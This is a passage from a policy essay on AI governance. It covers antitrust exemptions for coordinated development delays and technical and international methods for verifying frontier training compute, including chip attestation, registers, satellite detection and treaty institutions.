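The bill would therefore help most with joint delays and least with the ordinary conventions that a supervisor needs. Its safeguards are also weakest for joint delays. The bill states that its protection for sharing information does not permit price-fixing, dividing up markets or boycotts, but it doesn't repeat this for joint delays. The notices would be secret, and companies would not have to wait for an answer. A court could still reject a delay that was really meant to exclude a rival, but the rival might not find out about it for some time. Congress could fix this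 by extending the list of forbidden conduct to delays and requiring a summary of each notice to be published. The exemption also wouldn't protect the companies from competition authorities in Europe.

Earlier in the year, senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill, according to Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026). By the autumn, AI companies were asking Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, Law360 reported in *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. *How to Govern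 the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse".

The two requests may be consistent, since a company could want legal protection for voluntary cooperation while it waits for Congress. But the suspicion is reasonable when the companies that would agree on a delay also lead the market.

Cybersecurity offers a precedent for starting with guidance. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission announced that antitrust law should not prevent companies from sharing information about cyber threats. Companies remained uncertain, partly because guidance can't stop private lawsuits, and Congress passed an exemption 20 months later. New guidance for AI developers could come much sooner than a law and would probably be enough for shared tests and incident reports.

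Joint delays need legislation, which could be an exemption or a mandatory waiting period like the one Amodei proposes. Under his proposal, Congress would set the length of the delay and every covered developer would have to observe it, so the companies would not need to negotiate a delay among themselves.

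## Verifying training runs at home and across borders

A compute threshold or an agreed delay works only if outsiders can tell whether developers are keeping to it. For now, governments mostly rely on the developers' own figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the United States and the UK all lacked an independent technical way to check those figures.

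A dishonest company can declare a training run but understate the compute, or it can train a model without telling anyone. A supervisor who suspects an understatement knows which company to question and which records to request. An undeclared run is much harder to investigate, because the supervisor first has to find the chips.

### Checking a declared figure

Take Heron-3, the invented model from the sample declaration, which used 1.2 × 10^26 FLOPs over 90 days on 50,000 chips. Suppose its developer leaves out a quarter of the training tokens and declares 9 × 10^25, just under the American threshold. The supervisor could ask for four kinds of record:

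| Record | What it would show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud bill | 50,000 chips for 90 days, or 108 million chip-hours | How hard the chips worked, and on what |
| Electricity use | About 108 gigawatt-hours, at one kilowatt per chip | Whether the chips were training a model |
| Chip logs | How many operations each chip performed | Whether the developer altered the logs |
| Saved copies of the model | How the parameters changed between stages | Whether the developer supplied every copy |

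On these records, the declared figure implies a utilisation of 23% and the true figure implies 31%. Both are within the usual range, and the electricity use is consistent with either. If the developer had declared 9 × 10^24, the implied utilisation would be 2.3%, which is implausibly low. Checking bills and meters can therefore reveal a large understatement but not a small one near the threshold.

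Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold between a developer's hardware and model estimates as evidence of non-compliance. That seems too lenient, since they say the two normally differ by at most about a factor of two. A supervisor could reasonably ask for an explanation of any larger gap. The AI Act already helps, because it requires developers of general-purpose models to document their compute, training time and energy use, and the AI Office can request the documents.

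Chip logs are more precise. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already counts the operations it performs. But engineers designed the counters for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest form of metering against a dishonest operator, who can access them through the chip's control software.

An inspector could also repeat part of the training. The developer would save the parameters at regular intervals, with a record of the data used in between. The inspector would pick some intervals at random, rerun them and compare each result with the next saved copy. If Heron-3's developer had hidden all the extra training in one of 100 intervals, rerunning 20 would find it only one time in five and would take 2.4 × 10^25 FLOPs. The inspector would do better to start with the intervals in which the parameters changed most. Researchers have not yet made such schemes both secure and efficient.

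Finally, a supervisor can use a model's test scores to estimate how much compute its training probably needed. Surprisingly high scores are a reason to ask questions, but they could come from a better algorithm or a strong teacher model rather than extra compute.

### What a chip can attest

With hardware attestation, a chip signs a statement about what it ran. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. When the chip starts, it checks that its control software is genuine, computes a hash of the software and signs the hash with the key. Anyone who trusts the manufacturer can verify the signature without seeing the developer's data.

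The H100 can already sign such a report, and cloud customers can use it to confirm that their work is running on a genuine chip in a protected environment. A signed total of all the FLOPs in a frontier run, covering tens of thousands of chips, is still a proposal, as is attestation that would withstand a government with physical possession of the chips and the skill to open them.

One design would put a small extra processor in a tamper-resistant enclosure with each AI chip, to count the chip's operations and record what it did. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. Even if chipmakers started now, supervisors could not rely on them until between 2032 and 2034. Experts disagree about whether the hardest version is possible. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*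 reports opinions ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

Supervisors could use simpler devices sooner. The board describes power meters and network monitors that engineers could add to existing machines and that would detect tampering. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the traffic between a cluster and the outside world, so that nobody has to trust the individual chips. Someone would still have to check that the declared work could have produced the recorded traffic.

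### Finding a run nobody declared

Attestation reveals nothing about chips outside the system. To find those, a supervisor can start with the companies that rent chips out. Cloud providers already record how many chips a customer uses, for how long and with what network connections, for billing. Under the arrangement the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes, a developer would notify its government before a large run, and the provider would check for the notification before supplying the chips. This is a sensible, inexpensive check on developers that rent chips, but a much weaker one on Google or Microsoft, which would be checking themselves.

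The United States briefly had rules of this kind. A presidential order of October 2023 required cloud companies to identify foreign customers who trained highly capable models, and required owners to report any cluster with a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A new register would need a lower limit. The old limit would have excluded Heron-3's 50,000 chips, which have a combined peak of 5 × 10^19 operations per second but could pass 10^26 FLOPs in under three months.

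Governments could also keep a register that tracks each chip from the factory to its data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think this is feasible because so few companies are involved. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines.

A server could help to verify a tracked chip's location by sending it a coded message and timing the reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. That makes location checks one of the best-value measures in this field, although they don't show what a chip is doing.

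Tracking new chips does not locate existing ones. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but matched only 15% of the total to specific buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That would be enough for 20 clusters the size of Heron-3's.

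Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's account of what is visible with a simple calculation of training time, which assumes that each chip has a peak of 10^15 operations per second and runs at 40% utilisation.

| H100-class chips | Power | Visible cooling | Time to 10^25 FLOPs | Time to 10^26 FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant, unusual for the building's size | 1 month | 9.5 months |
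| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hotel or hospital | 9.5 months | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | 8 years | 79 years |

In one study, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one. A developer would need most of a year or longer to reach the American threshold of 10^26 FLOPs at a site too small for such a program to detect, so the threshold is fairly easy to police in this respect.

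Lower compute thresholds are harder to verify. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found that treaty proposals mostly set limits between 10^21 and 10^25 FLOPs. A thousand chips in an ordinary-looking building could reach 10^24 FLOPs in a month. A treaty would also have to lower its threshold as algorithms improved, and each reduction would make violations harder to find.

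The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. But the limit assumes that nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. Protecting whistleblowers would help, because a cluster of that size needs builders, engineers and electricity suppliers, any of whom might report it.

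### Split runs, inference chips and trade secrets

A developer could divide a run among several cloud companies. If five providers each hosted a fifth of Heron-3's training, each would see only 2.4 × 10^25 FLOPs, too little to trigger a report at the 10^26 threshold. A supervisor could add the pieces together if every provider reported runs well below that threshold and identified each customer's real owners, so that five shell companies with the same owners would count as one customer.

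Training a model across distant sites used to be impractical because the chips have to exchange so much data. Ansari reports that start-ups have now trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Heron-3 used a hundred times as many parameters for each token, so the method is not yet proven at the frontier. Still, a verification system designed around single large sites could become outdated quickly.

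Inference, which means running a finished model for customers, uses many of the same chips as training. A company could register a cluster for inference and train on it at night. Automated classifiers have identified training with 95% accuracy from data such as power use and network traffic, though only where nobody was trying to disguise the workload. Even at that accuracy, a classifier would raise many false alarms. If 20 of 1,000 large jobs were training runs and the classifier was right 95% of the time for both training and other jobs, it would flag 19 training runs and 49 other jobs.

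A forum proposal, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, would record a cluster's traffic with network taps, then examine random samples in a computer room with no outside connection. If the declared model would not have produced the recorded answers, the cluster was doing something else. But reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from inference, because the model generates its attempts through inference. A supervisor would also have to check whether the developer later used the outputs for training.

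All of these checks risk exposing secrets. A rerun needs the developer's data and parameters, and even the size and location of a cluster can be sensitive. Lawfare describes a way around this. One side runs an agreed program on its private data, and the other can confirm that the program ran correctly but sees only the result. Recent chips already include hardware for this, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that it is secure against every government. The hardware may be good enough for domestic supervision, where officials can enter the building and courts can punish a leak.

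### Belfield's four institutions

Officials have no such powers in another country. Governments can use satellites without permission, but inspections need the other country's consent, and signed chip records need common rules for hardware. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten methods along these lines. Rivals with little trust in each other can begin with the methods that need no permission, but these fail for small sites.

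*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sets out four institutions that could build up the necessary cooperation. Access to advanced chips is a main reason to take part in each.

1. **Domestic regulation.** Governments would require notice of frontier runs, then risk assessments and perhaps eventually approval in advance. Auditors would receive anonymised usage reports from the largest data centres.
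2. **An International AI Agency.** Like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), it would set standards, monitor compliance and help member countries to share the benefits of the technology.
3. **A Secure Chips Agreement.** Like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, it would make trade depend on compliance. Members would export large quantities of advanced chips only to countries that met the agency's standards.
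4. **A joint allied project.** The United States, its allies and leading companies would pool their money and chips to train frontier models together.

The agency and the chip agreement depend on each other. Without the agreement, the agency could find a violation but do little about it. With it, a country that broke the rules would lose its supply of chips, and could not rely on a stockpile for long because new chips soon make old ones uncompetitive.

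The joint project would leave far fewer runs to verify. Belfield ranks it above purely private or national projects on legitimacy, safety and resistance to misuse, but last on feasibility. He expected a frontier run to need up to 10^29 FLOPs by 2030 and hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. His closest model is the F-35 fighter programme, which he admits is notorious for delays and overruns.

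Belfield thought the first steps had already been taken. One was the 2023 US executive order, which the president revoked four months after Belfield finished the paper. The EU has since gained enforcement powers, so the domestic stage he describes is further along in Europe than in the United States, where most of the models are trained.

He also thought an agency of US allies was more likely than one that included China, because China objected to export controls and the US feared espionage. Such an agency could reassure the allies about one another, but it would not verify the runs that most worry the US government. Belfield answers that a chip agreement would at least let China regain access to chips by accepting checks, which the existing controls don't allow.

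### Where the nuclear comparison holds and fails

The comparison with nuclear controls works best for physical inputs. Producing enriched uranium and training frontier models both require rare equipment, large sites and a lot of money. The AI supply chain is even more concentrated, since many steps have only one to three companies, while the nuclear goods under international export controls have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. Inspections can also grow gradually, as they did in the nuclear regime. The IAEA was founded in 1957, but countries only agreed on its model for full inspections in the early 1970s.

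The comparison with nuclear inspection works much less well for the trained model. A thief can copy a model in hours, and inspecting data centres will not recover the copy. The compute needed for a given capability also keeps falling as algorithms improve, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not fall in this way. Nuclear inspectors can take samples that reveal past enrichment, but a chip keeps no comparable trace of past training runs unless someone has installed a device to record them.

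AI data centres also do far more ordinary commercial work than enrichment plants, so inspectors would see more trade secrets. This kind of objection has stopped verification before, when the American drug industry lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention for fear of losing secrets. Belfield would limit inspectors to checking randomly chosen chips for tampering.

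*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) concludes that the foreseeable problems could be reduced to levels that past arms control managed. But governments would first need affordable ways to inspect chips without learning secrets, and an initial system, even one with gaps, that they could complete quickly once they had the political will. Because the hardware takes a long time to prepare, it makes sense to fund this work before there is a treaty to verify.

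### Mutual recognition

Google suggests that other countries accept models that FARO has verified. This would be a lighter arrangement than any treaty, and developers would avoid repeating similar tests for each government.

Google's wording makes recognition one-way, with FARO setting "the global benchmark", though Thomas reads the plan as mutual. Either version covers models that a company wants to sell but would not reveal an undeclared run or a model for internal or military use. Recognition can therefore reduce the cost of compliance, but it cannot replace verification.

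Recognition also depends on trust between regulators, but FARO's early procedural audits would show foreign governments only that a company had followed its own policy. To fill this gap, an international body could certify countries rather than companies, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization does for air safety. Belfield discusses this idea as an alternative to his agency. Countries could then recognise approvals from any certified country's regulator. Governments would accept this more easily than foreign inspectors in their data centres, though the body would learn less about each run.

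### What governments did in 2026

The EU concentrated on enforcing its own law, which also binds American and Chinese companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe. But Erben and colleagues note that about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe. Although the AI Office can demand a foreign developer's records, it would need another government's help to check them against the hardware there.

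The United States and China held three summits. After the first, in Beijing in May, China announced a dialogue on AI, but the United States at first made no matching statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that, after a summit in Washington in September, both governments confirmed the dialogue, scheduled an exchange for November and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents.

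The United States and China announced their AI safety channel under different names. The White House told reporters that the two leaders had settled on the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But in the statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), Washington announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and Beijing an "AI Dialogue". The difference in names is harmless, but the channel could not work reliably until the two sides shared a definition of an incident.

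An incident channel is useful in a crisis, but it does not provide verification, because each government decides what to report. At the third summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November, the United States and China agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, just after the United States had tightened its chip controls, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. Those disputes matter for verification because a chip register would require China to disclose the hardware that Washington is trying to limit.

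The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026), and compliance would be extremely difficult to check. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices such as weapons, but better prospects for large data centres. Countries could install special verification hardware in these centres and build another data centre, checked by both sides, to analyse the evidence without exposing secrets.

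Researchers from China and Western countries have started to work out the details of verification. On 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, set out how governments could turn broad safety goals into specific claims that the other side can check. They discuss three approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and call for joint research on tools that both countries would trust. A sensible first project would be to test such tools on a small cluster that holds no secrets, which neither government would have to treat as a concession.
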